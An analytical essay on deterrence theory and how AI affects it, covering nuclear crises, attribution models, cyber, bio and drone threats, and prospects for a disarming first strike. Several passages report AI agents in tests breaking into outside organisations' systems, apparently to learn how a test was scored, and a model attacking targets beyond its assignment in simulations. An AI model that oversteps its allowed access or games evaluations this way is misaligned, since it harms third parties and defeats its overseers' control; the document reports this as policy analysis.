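In crises over third countries, nuclear-armed defenders have usually succeeded. Among the 24 cases since the Second World War, Fearon counted 12 successes in 15 for defenders with nuclear weapons and 2 in 9 for those without. Yet he thought a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger in at most two of these cases. He attributed the difference to what challengers chose to dispute. Only one of the 15 nuclear-armed defenders bordered the country it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others. Challengers seem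 to have avoided disputes over what nuclear powers cared about most, which would mean the weapons deterred them before any crisis began.

Nuclear weapons seem less useful for compelling a rival to give something up. Scholars have long thought this harder than deterring a rival, as Sechser notes in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. In 2013 he and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 demands that states had backed with military threats. Nuclear-armed states got what they demanded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that nuclear weapons are a poor tool for taking territory, and that using them over a minor demand would do the threatening state too much harm for the threat to be believed.

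The same selection problem affects Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison of nuclear and non-nuclear states. A nuclear power may get easy concessions without making a threat, or may make bolder demands because it is strong. Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to achieve its goals, though that side has often had other advantages too. Both results could be right, because Kroenig compares nuclear states only with one another.

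### Safe at the top, dangerous below?

Two nuclear-armed rivals may feel freer to fight small wars because each expects the other to avoid a nuclear one. Glenn Snyder described this in 1961, and it became known as the stability–instability paradox. It applies when both sides have a secure second-strike capability.

Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two versions of the paradox. In the red-line version, fear of nuclear war reliably limits how far fighting escalates, so states feel safe enough to attack below that limit. In the brinkmanship version, any fighting carries some risk of getting out of control, and states exploit that risk to win concessions, much as Schelling described.

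India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following spring, Pakistani soldiers and irregular fighters occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought until July to drive them out but ordered its air force not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew its remaining forces under American pressure. The two armies together lost roughly 1,000 men, about the threshold for a war in many datasets.

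Pakistan's planners may have expected nuclear weapons to discourage a large Indian response. Paul Kapur argues that the weapons made Pakistan bolder, while Sumit Ganguly stresses that they kept the war small. The paradox predicts both effects, but the first is harder to see because Pakistan had already fought India over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965 and did not need nuclear weapons to want to try again.

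In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist sites, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The two countries then attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for three days, until a ceasefire on 10 May. Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters. Pakistan reported about 50 deaths and India about 20, though each claimed to have done the other more harm.

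India had gone much further than at Kargil, where it stayed on its own side of the Line of Control. Pakistan's nuclear weapons evidently did not deter air strikes on its heartland, but India sent no ground troops and described its first strikes as limited, which fits the red-line version. The brinkmanship version also fits, because on the last day Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, then denied it, and American officials pressed both sides to stop.

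The lack of nuclear escalation does not show which of the two versions is right. If each such clash carried a 2% risk of nuclear war, ten clashes in a row would still have an 82% chance of passing without one. Johnson also cites Francesco Bailo and Benjamin Goldsmith's warning that most research on the paradox concerns India and Pakistan or the United States and the Soviet Union. Researchers picked these rivalries partly because they seemed to show the paradox at work.

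In August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and seized around 1,000 square kilometres, even though Russia had the world's largest nuclear arsenal and Putin had hinted at using it since the first day of the war. He did not use nuclear weapons in response, and Russian forces took until the following spring to recover most of the land.

This case resembles Egypt's attack in 1973 and Argentina's in 1982, in which states without nuclear weapons attacked a nuclear-armed opponent for limited aims. It was not a stalemate of the kind Snyder described, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already being invaded, so a threat of punishment added less to the danger it faced than it would have in peacetime. Its troops also never came close to threatening Moscow or the survival of the Russian state. Russia's threats probably had more effect on NATO governments,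 which sent weapons but no troops to fight, and for a long time restricted how Ukraine could use those weapons inside Russia.

### How large are the effects?

Fearon reports a version of Huth's statistical equation that shows roughly how much particular conditions matter in a crisis. The table shows how each condition would change the chance that a defender's threat succeeds if that chance were otherwise 50%, along with the range of values that are reasonably likely given the data.

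| Condition | Estimated chance of success | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The defender matches the challenger's military moves | 83% | 49% to 96% |
| The defender's diplomacy is firm but flexible | 86% | 52% to 97% |
| The defender has nuclear weapons | 80% | 35% to 97% |

Each estimate is large, but the ranges are so wide that the true effects could be small, and the effect of nuclear weapons could even be negative. A defender's behaviour also depends on its opponent's, because it is easier to be firm but flexible towards a challenger that is looking for a way out.

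The best-supported findings therefore concern the circumstances of a threat more than its severity. Threats made in a crisis tend to work against a challenger that was probing for an easy gain and can accept not getting it. They tend to fail against a challenger that expected resistance before it began. Deterrence is probably also more likely to work if the defender can prevent a quick victory, and if it responds without giving way or adding to the pressure. None of the studies isolates the effect of making the threatened punishment ten times worse, although much of nuclear strategy depends on that effect.

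There is even less evidence about threats of nuclear retaliation between states that could destroy each other. Since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be 46%. At 3% a year, it would still be nearly 10%.

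## Can threats of retaliation deter attacks carried out with AI?

In all 58 crises that Huth and Russett studied, the defender knew which government it was facing. The victim of an AI-enabled attack may not know who carried it out or whether anyone intended it.

A threat of punishment needs five things to work. The defender must be able to identify the attacker confidently enough to act, which is called attribution. Someone must have chosen to attack, because a threat can only influence choices. Both sides must know roughly which acts will bring retaliation. The attacker must value something that the defender can damage. And the response must come soon enough to affect the attacker or discourage the next attacker.

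How AI changes these conditions depends on the kind of attack. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares AI to electricity because it is a general-purpose technology that armed forces build into many other things. The table shows whether each condition holds for four kinds of attack.

| | Cyber operations | Biological weapons made with AI help | Autonomous drone attacks | Covert influence |
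|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacker | Often, but with some doubt | Doubtful | Usually in war, less often in peacetime | Often suspected, hard to prove |
| Someone chose to attack | Usually, but AI agents may act without orders | Yes, unless it was a laboratory accident | Usually, but a drone may go astray | Yes |
| Recognised threshold | Only for very destructive attacks | Yes | Yes for deaths, unclear for incursions | No |
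| Something to lose | States do, criminals abroad have less | States do, some individuals and groups do not | States do, some groups have little | States do |
| Response in time | Often months later | Possibly years later | Usually | Often after the vote |

A government that released a deadly virus would clearly have crossed a threshold, but its victims might struggle to prove who did it. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Notes in the letters suggested an Islamist attack. The FBI pursued the wrong American scientist for years. In 2008 it named another, Bruce Ivins, shortly after he killed himself. An epidemic could be even harder to trace, because it might have begun naturally.

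Drone attacks leave wreckage and visible damage, so punishment is more promising against them. However, it may be unclear whether anyone chose the target. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Poland called the incursion deliberate and Russia denied targeting Poland. NATO aircraft shot down some of the drones, but nobody struck Russia in return. Lonergan notes that drones can already evade countermeasures and close in on targets autonomously. The more autonomous drones become, the easier it is to blame an attack on a malfunction.

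There is no recognised threshold for retaliating against covert influence. Governments openly try to sway foreign voters, and nobody has settled how many fake accounts would justify a reprisal. Retaliation also tends to come late. The United States expelled 35 Russian officials over interference in its 2016 election, but only seven weeks after the vote.

### Retaliating against the wrong country

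In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, its Defense Department found intruders in military computer networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators suspected Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case to introduce a model with one defender and several possible attackers. The defender sees clues that can mislead it into seeing an attack where there was none, missing a real one, or blaming the wrong country. The model assumes that the defender always gains by punishing the real attacker, which sets aside the doubts about credibility discussed earlier. But the defender loses by punishing the wrong country, so it retaliates only when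 it is sure enough who attacked.

In the model, a country attacks if

gain from attacking > damage from retaliation × (chance of retaliation if it attacks − chance of retaliation if it does not)

The subtraction matters because a country that will take the blame anyway has less reason to hold back.

Suppose two countries, A and B, attack equally often. Clues point to the real attacker 80% of the time, and the defender retaliates if it is at least 75% sure who attacked. When the clues point to B, the defender is 80% sure that B attacked, so it retaliates against B.

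If A begins to attack three times as often, the same clues make the defender only 57% sure that B is guilty, and it no longer retaliates against B. B can then attack up to 2.25 times as often as before, at which point the defender is again 75% sure. One country's attacks thus make it harder to identify another's. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because of its earlier attacks.

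Promising harsh retaliation against one suspect can also let another attack unpunished. Suppose two countries, A and B, would each gain 50 from an attack, and retaliation does 100 of damage. If the defender retaliates against whichever country the evidence points to, each expects to lose 80 by attacking, which is more than it would gain. If the defender instead promises to answer every attack by striking A, then A loses 100 by attacking but B loses nothing. Doubling the damage to A would not deter B. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues object for this reason to an American policy focused only on China and Russia.

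In the model, a defender that becomes more willing to retaliate against every suspect deters all of them better. But if it focuses its suspicion or retaliation on suspect A, suspect B can attack with less risk of retaliation.

Better detection can also weaken deterrence. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, country A, country B or neither gets a chance to attack, with equal probability. The defender misses a third of each country's attacks. Every attack by A that it detects looks like A's work. Of the attacks by B that it detects, half also look like A's work and half leave a trace that only B leaves. The defender retaliates if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. This deters both countries from attacks that would gain them little.

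The defender then finds a way to notice every attack by A, but the attacks it used to miss leave the same trace as B's. The trace no longer proves that B is guilty, so the defender stops retaliating against B, and B attacks at every opportunity. Because B attacks more often, an attack that looks like A's is more likely than before to be B's. The defender is no longer sure enough to retaliate against A either, so A also attacks at every opportunity.

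| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A's attacks that the defender notices | 67% | 100% |
| How sure it is of A's guilt when an attack looks like A's | 76% | 67% |
| How sure it is of B's guilt when it finds B's trace | 100% | 50% |
| Share of its opportunities in which A attacks | 80% | 100% |
| Share of its opportunities in which B attacks | 50% | 100% |

Better evidence can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. In another example, American analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, they suspect a false alarm and retaliate less often than before. North Korea then attacks in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

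These results assume that attackers know how well the defender can detect and identify them. A secret improvement in either ability can only help the defender. Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in the model, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can tell who carried them out. Baliga and colleagues recommend that a defender commit to retaliating more strongly when the evidence is clear, and perhaps less strongly when it is ambiguous.

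### What AI does to attribution

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People still chose the targets and approved the key steps, and a threat of retaliation might deter people in that role.

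Anthropic blamed the campaign on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It expressed "high confidence" in this in its shorter announcement, but its full report doesn't set out the evidence. Qasim (2025) notes in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that analysts wanted technical details that outsiders could check. Anthropic could close the accounts and warn the victims without convincing anyone else of who was responsible. A government that wanted to retaliate would have to persuade its allies, and it would deter the next campaign only if the attackers believed that it could trace them.

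The case also shows that AI can help with attribution. A company that runs a model for its customers can see what they ask it to do, and investigators of an ordinary intrusion don't have that information. But attackers can avoid being seen this way by running a model on their own computers.

AI also makes an attacker's skill a weaker clue to who they are. CyberScoop, reporting on a later Anthropic study, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that AI has removed state hackers' advantage in skill over lone criminals. Suppose states carry out ten sophisticated attacks a year and criminals carry out one. An investigator who knows only that an attack was sophisticated can be 91% sure that a state was behind it. If AI lets criminals carry out ten as well, that falls to 50%. The people whose activity Anthropic disrupted included Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools, so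 even an attack correctly traced to China may not have involved its government.

### What has deterrence achieved in cyberspace?

No cyberattack has come close to the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that Leon Panetta, then the American defense secretary, warned of in 2012. The most expensive so far, the Russian attack known as NotPetya, spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to a White House estimate. The United States publicly blamed Russia eight months later and then imposed sanctions.

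One explanation is that the threat of retaliation works against large attacks. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that a major attack draws more investigators and gives the attackers more chances to make a mistake, so they can't count on staying anonymous. The victim also has more reason to respond, and the response doesn't have to be a cyberattack. In 2019, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers.

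Another explanation is that large cyberattacks are difficult. Breaking into a power company's network is easier than shutting down its power stations for weeks. A government already at war can often do more damage with missiles, as Russia has in Ukraine. States may also prefer to use their access to networks for spying or to save it for a war.

AI makes attacks easier without necessarily making them less risky, so it is important to know which explanation is right. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale (*Path to Astra*). In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a version without its cyber safeguards attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).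 Simulations don't show how often such attacks would succeed against real defences, but if difficulty was the main restraint on large attacks, that restraint is probably getting weaker.

Threats have done little to stop smaller attacks. In the early 2000s, intruders stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in a series of attacks called Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate, which Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes to doubt about who was responsible. The United States might not have retaliated even if it had known, since it also spies on other governments' networks and would not want every theft of secrets to start a conflict. A single theft rarely justifies a dangerous response, even if thousands of thefts add up to a large loss.

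Lonergan judges that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in particular situations. This contradicts the usual view that general deterrence is easier than deterring a rival who is already threatening to attack.

Some strategists think deterrence is the wrong goal for these smaller attacks. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in 2017 that rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact, so a government that waits for an attack and then punishes it will always be too late. They proposed persistent engagement, which means continually finding and disrupting a rival's operations, including inside foreign networks. US Cyber Command adopted the idea in 2018. That November, around the time of the American elections, it reportedly cut off a Russian propaganda company's internet connection.

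Supporters of deterrence reply that a rival may mistake this disruption for preparation for war and respond in kind, as in the spiral model. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the disruption works, because they don't know how many attacks it prevented. But the two sides disagree less than it seems, because persistent engagement is largely a form of denial, and its supporters generally accept that the threat of retaliation restrains attacks comparable to an act of war. Neither approach depends much on whether a person or an AI system carries out the intrusion, as long as somebody ordered it.

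### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents also probed US government websites that summer.

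A threat of retaliation couldn't have prevented these intrusions in the usual way, because no person decided to attack. It could have influenced earlier decisions about how securely to isolate the agents. But legal liability or regulation can do that too, with much less danger than a threat of force against the company's country.

The danger would be greater if a company's AI agents broke into a rival country's military networks. OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A government that feared war might not wait that long for an explanation, and might not believe it.

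Attacks that no government ordered could also make deliberate ones harder to deter. In Baliga and colleagues' model, they would act much like false alarms, because the defender sees signs of an attack that no rival chose to make. Suppose the defender traces ten intrusions a year to a rival country, whose government ordered nine of them. The defender can be 90% sure that any one of them was deliberate. If AI agents add five more that nobody ordered, the defender can be only 60% sure.

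A defender that retaliates when it is at least 75% sure will now hold back. The rival can then double its attacks from nine to eighteen before the defender is again sure enough to retaliate, and blame each one on a badly supervised AI agent.

### Attackers who cannot be threatened

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon also considers how advanced AI, including AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, would affect international security. He worries less about war between great powers than about "the democratization of WMDs and mass subversion". AI might help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or run propaganda campaigns that destroy trust within a society.

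Fearon worries slightly less about states, because they can deter each other from using such weapons, can agree on arms control, and risk infecting their own people. An individual who plans to die in an attack has none of these reasons for restraint. Fearon doesn't say outright that threats can't deter such a person, but it follows from the same reasoning.

With 8 billion people in the world, even very rare intentions matter. Suppose one person in a hundred million, or 80 people, would release a deadly virus if they could. If one person in 100,000 has the ability, and ability is unrelated to intention, the expected number of people with both is 0.0008. If AI gives the ability to one person in a hundred, that number rises to 0.8. This calculation leaves out any effect that threats of retaliation might have.

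It is uncertain how much AI increases the ability to carry out attacks. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists this as an open question for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Fearon notes that someone who knows how to make a weapon must still manufacture and spread it, though a disease that spreads by itself would remove part of the difficulty. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. It then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that Anthropic had found someone asking Claude for help in making a virus more harmful, but the request doesn't show that the person could have succeeded.

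Many non-state attackers have something to lose. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in 2006 that governments can deter some terrorist groups by threatening their political goals, even when their members are willing to die. A group that wants to govern a territory may avoid an attack if it would lose all its supporters as a result. The prospect of such a loss is less likely to restrain a group that wants to end the world, or a person acting alone out of hatred.

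### Denial, resilience and responsible states

An attacker that expects to remain unknown can ignore the threat of retaliation, but it still has to weigh its chance of success against the effort. Suppose an attack takes 2 units of effort to prepare and would bring a prize worth 10 units of effort. The attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20%. Denial deters the attack by pushing the chance below 20%. Resilience, which means limiting the damage and recovering quickly, makes the prize smaller. If it cuts the prize to 5 units, the attacker needs a chance of success above 40%.

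AI may also reduce the cost of preparing an attack. If that cost falls from 2 to 0.2, a prize of 10 justifies an attack with just over a 2% chance of success. Defences that discouraged an expensive attack may not discourage thousands of cheap ones.

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence, though Anthropic earns money by selling Claude. The balance between attack and defence will probably vary by defender. A large bank can repair its systems quickly, while a small hospital may rely on old equipment that nobody updates.

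For biological weapons, denial means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from people who would misuse them. AI companies can refuse certain requests, and firms that make genetic material can check their orders. Fearon doubts this approach mainly because the same knowledge has enormous medical benefits, so broad restrictions would sacrifice some of those benefits and governments would struggle to monitor prohibited work.

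Vaccines, stockpiles and backup systems work no matter who the attacker is, and they also help after an accident or an attack that nobody ordered. But they can't save the first victims of an epidemic, and an attacker who just wants to kill may consider even a limited outbreak a success. There is also no obvious backup for trust that a propaganda campaign has destroyed.

Holding states responsible is a way to threaten punishment when the attackers themselves are out of reach. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed in 2010 that governments should answer for any cyberattack from their territory, even one they had not approved. This would give governments a strong reason to control their hackers. Baliga and colleagues object that the location of a server is weak evidence of who is responsible, so the policy would lead to retaliation against innocent countries. It would also reward anyone who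 wanted to start a conflict between two other countries by attacking one through computers in the other.

The threat may fail even when a host government can clearly act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden. They refused, and an American-led invasion removed them from power within three months.

A narrower rule would hold a government responsible for what it does after another country warns it. A threat can influence a government's choice about whether to investigate an attack or stop a known group. The rule could also cover AI companies, since their governments can require them to isolate their agents and report escapes. It would be less effective against attacks that use models anyone can download, because no government can recall those models. To prove its accusation, the victim might have to reveal how it traced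 the attack, which would help the next attacker avoid detection.

Fearon hopes that the United States and China will cooperate to keep such weapons from individuals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Both countries would be vulnerable to an engineered disease, whoever released it. But each government would find it harder to check that the other was keeping this kind of agreement than a nuclear one, because dangerous biological research can look much like ordinary medical research, while uranium enrichment requires large and unusual facilities.

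## Could AI let an attacker escape nuclear retaliation?

To escape nuclear retaliation, a government that starts a full-scale war would have to take away its victim's ability to retaliate, since staying anonymous will not help. It could find and destroy nearly all of the victim's nuclear weapons, stop the order to launch them, or shoot down whatever the victim launches. AI might help with all of these.

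### How near is "nearly all"?

Suppose the victim has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, two survive. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
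| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

In the first section, a comfortable attacker facing damage of 1,000 attacked only if it put the chance of retaliation below 0.8%. If a single surviving weapon would do that damage, this attacker can tolerate only about one failure in 25,000 attempts to destroy a weapon. A desperate attacker, with a limit of 5.8%, can tolerate about one in 3,300.

Failures may not be independent, which can raise or lower the attacker's chance of destroying every weapon. If all 200 attempts succeed or fail together, the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying all the weapons and a 1% chance of destroying none. If it is instead certain to destroy 198 weapons but has no missiles left for the other two, it has no chance of destroying them all. An average of two weapons survive in both cases.

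A shared fault lowers the chance of success most for an attack that otherwise looks almost certain to work. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that decoys fool every sensor and ruin the whole attack. The chance of complete success then falls from 13% to 12% for the attacker with 99% accuracy, but from 98% to 88% for the one with 99.99%.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. Seawater blocks radar and most similar signals, so navies have to listen for submarines. This is difficult because the ocean is vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided under water.

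AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from underwater microphones, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that searches for wakes. Underwater drones might then follow a submarine once another sensor has found it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones could do this reliably, because small vehicles carry little power and communicate poorly under water. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would require better batteries and electronics as well as better AI.

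The defender can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keep its submarines in waters that its own forces guard. Andrew Lim, whom Fearon cites, suggests keeping submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not follow.

Submarines have been easier to find in the past. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Small fleets are also at greater risk. Britain normally has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an attacker would need to find only that one at sea and could strike the others in port.

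Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because satellites and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can examine, and public photographs of the trucks could help train the software. The attacker doesn't need a truck's exact position if it can narrow the search to an area small enough to destroy.

However, the truck can move while the attacker's missile is in flight. If it could drive in any direction at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres after half an hour. If the missile takes only ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed makes either circle four times as large.

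The attacker would have to solve this problem for every truck at about the same time. The defender can make it harder with nets, tunnels and decoys. Lonergan cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may help with deception and so act as a "fog of war machine".

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Bombers are easier targets when parked at known bases. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia in trucks. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Ukraine's security service said AI had guided some drones after they lost contact with their operators.

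The attack showed that a major nuclear power could leave some of its most valuable aircraft exposed to cheap weapons. But it did not hit Russia's missile silos, mobile launchers or submarines, which carry most of its long-range nuclear warheads, and many bombers survived. The attack still succeeded for Ukraine, which wanted to weaken a bomber force that was firing conventional missiles at its cities. The same damage would not have let an attacker escape nuclear retaliation.

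Smuggling can also help the side that retaliates. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state facing perfect missile defences might hide small nuclear devices in enemy territory, much as Ukraine had hidden its drones.

### Stopping the order or the missiles

An attacker might try to cut the weapons off from the leaders who can order their use. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a network, though he notes that AI will help defenders too. Outsiders can't judge how vulnerable these networks are, because governments keep the details secret.

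AI would not help a bomb reach a bunker 700 metres underground. Governments can also keep critical computers disconnected from outside networks and use several independent ways to send orders. An intruder risks discovery while waiting inside the network and can't test its malicious software there without risking war. Fearon adds that an attack would usually disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

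Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

Missile defence has to stop warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour. The AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says the United States has only 44 interceptors for this, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead and their failures were independent, it would stop about 96% of the warheads it engaged. But it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and would have only a 63% chance of stopping all 11.

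AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors. However, a rival can disguise its missile tests so that the software learns from misleading data. The rival can also add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, or use weapons that avoid missile defences. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself.

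Even imperfect missile defences would help an attacker that had already destroyed most of its target's weapons. Suppose a first strike had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 single-warhead missiles. If defences then shot down 90% of any that survived, the chance that none landed would rise from 13% to 82%. But weapons may survive in groups. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If it launched them all, the same defences would let about 20 through.

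### Why Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", argues that advanced AI is unlikely to make either a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence reliable. Without one of these, even a state with a far larger economy and army could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

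A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and many of them would depend on equipment or people that can fail, however capable the AI. Nobody could rehearse the strike against the real target. To be 95% confident that the strike would fail less than once in 25,000 attempts, an attacker would need about 75,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure.

The defender can respond without advanced AI, for example by adding decoys, hiding weapons in new places, or choosing its moves at random. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, the attacker's AI can't work out the choice before the order goes out, however intelligent it is.

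Fearon accepts that this reasoning would fail if AI could do almost anything, such as control the minds of a rival's leaders. He doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems.

Fearon's argument about testing depends on the attacker recognising how little it knows. Japan in 1941 and Russia in 2022 also went to war on plans they could not test against the real enemy. Neither expected nuclear retaliation if its plan failed, though, and a leader who did would have much stronger reasons to doubt his advisers. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

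Winter-Levy and Lalwani largely agree with Fearon that the odds are against the attacker. Lalwani imagines telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not risk the country on it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union.

But they think much depends on whether AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. A rival would probably notice a new network of satellites or interceptors, but it might not notice software that suddenly extracts much more information from data the United States already collects. The rival could then be vulnerable without knowing it.

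### Could a large lead outpace the defender?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has been infeasible mainly because it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the advantage would shift to the side building interceptors.

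Pimpale assumes that by the mid-2030s AI can do most of the design, engineering and office work of making weapons, and that either the United States or China is far ahead. He expects this to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading country could then deploy satellites to find submarines and trucks, more precise missiles, and about 100,000 interceptors in space. He estimates this would take two to five years.

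His own evidence casts doubt on a tenfold fall in costs. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration, and 31–51% on production. If AI made research and administration free but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. To fall tenfold, production would also have to become 68–80% cheaper. Even then, a $10 million interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile in his example.

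Pimpale answers that research and testing also make components expensive. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he attributes much of this to small production runs. Spread over 100,000 interceptors, research would cost little per unit with or without AI, and the remaining cost would be mostly materials, assembly and launch. The interceptors would also orbit the Earth, so only a small share would be near a given launch site at any moment. The attacker might therefore have to add many interceptors for each missile that its rival adds.

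The attacker would also need a long lead. Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, far less than the two to five years that construction would take. He thinks the lead could grow as AI helps develop better AI, but concedes that the speed of physical experiments would limit progress in weapons however capable AI became. A rival that saw thousands of new satellites could start building decoys and tunnels before the network was complete.

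His argument is strongest for a surprise attack in peacetime. Most submarines are in port then, and Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and he thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. But preparations on this scale would be hard to hide, and a suspicious target could send more submarines and launchers out of their bases. A rival's large AI lead therefore seems more dangerous to a nuclear power with a small or poorly protected force than to an alert one with many kinds of weapons.

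### When a partial advantage is dangerous

Strategists disagree about whether destroying 90% of a rival's weapons would be useful. Many academics think it would not, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On this view, being able to limit the damage also makes a threat to escalate more believable. AI cannot settle the disagreement, because the disagreement is about how much loss leaders would accept.

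The state whose weapons are at risk may react before its rival can destroy even half of them. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if a rival's AI could reliably locate its submarines. It might then rely more on launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands.

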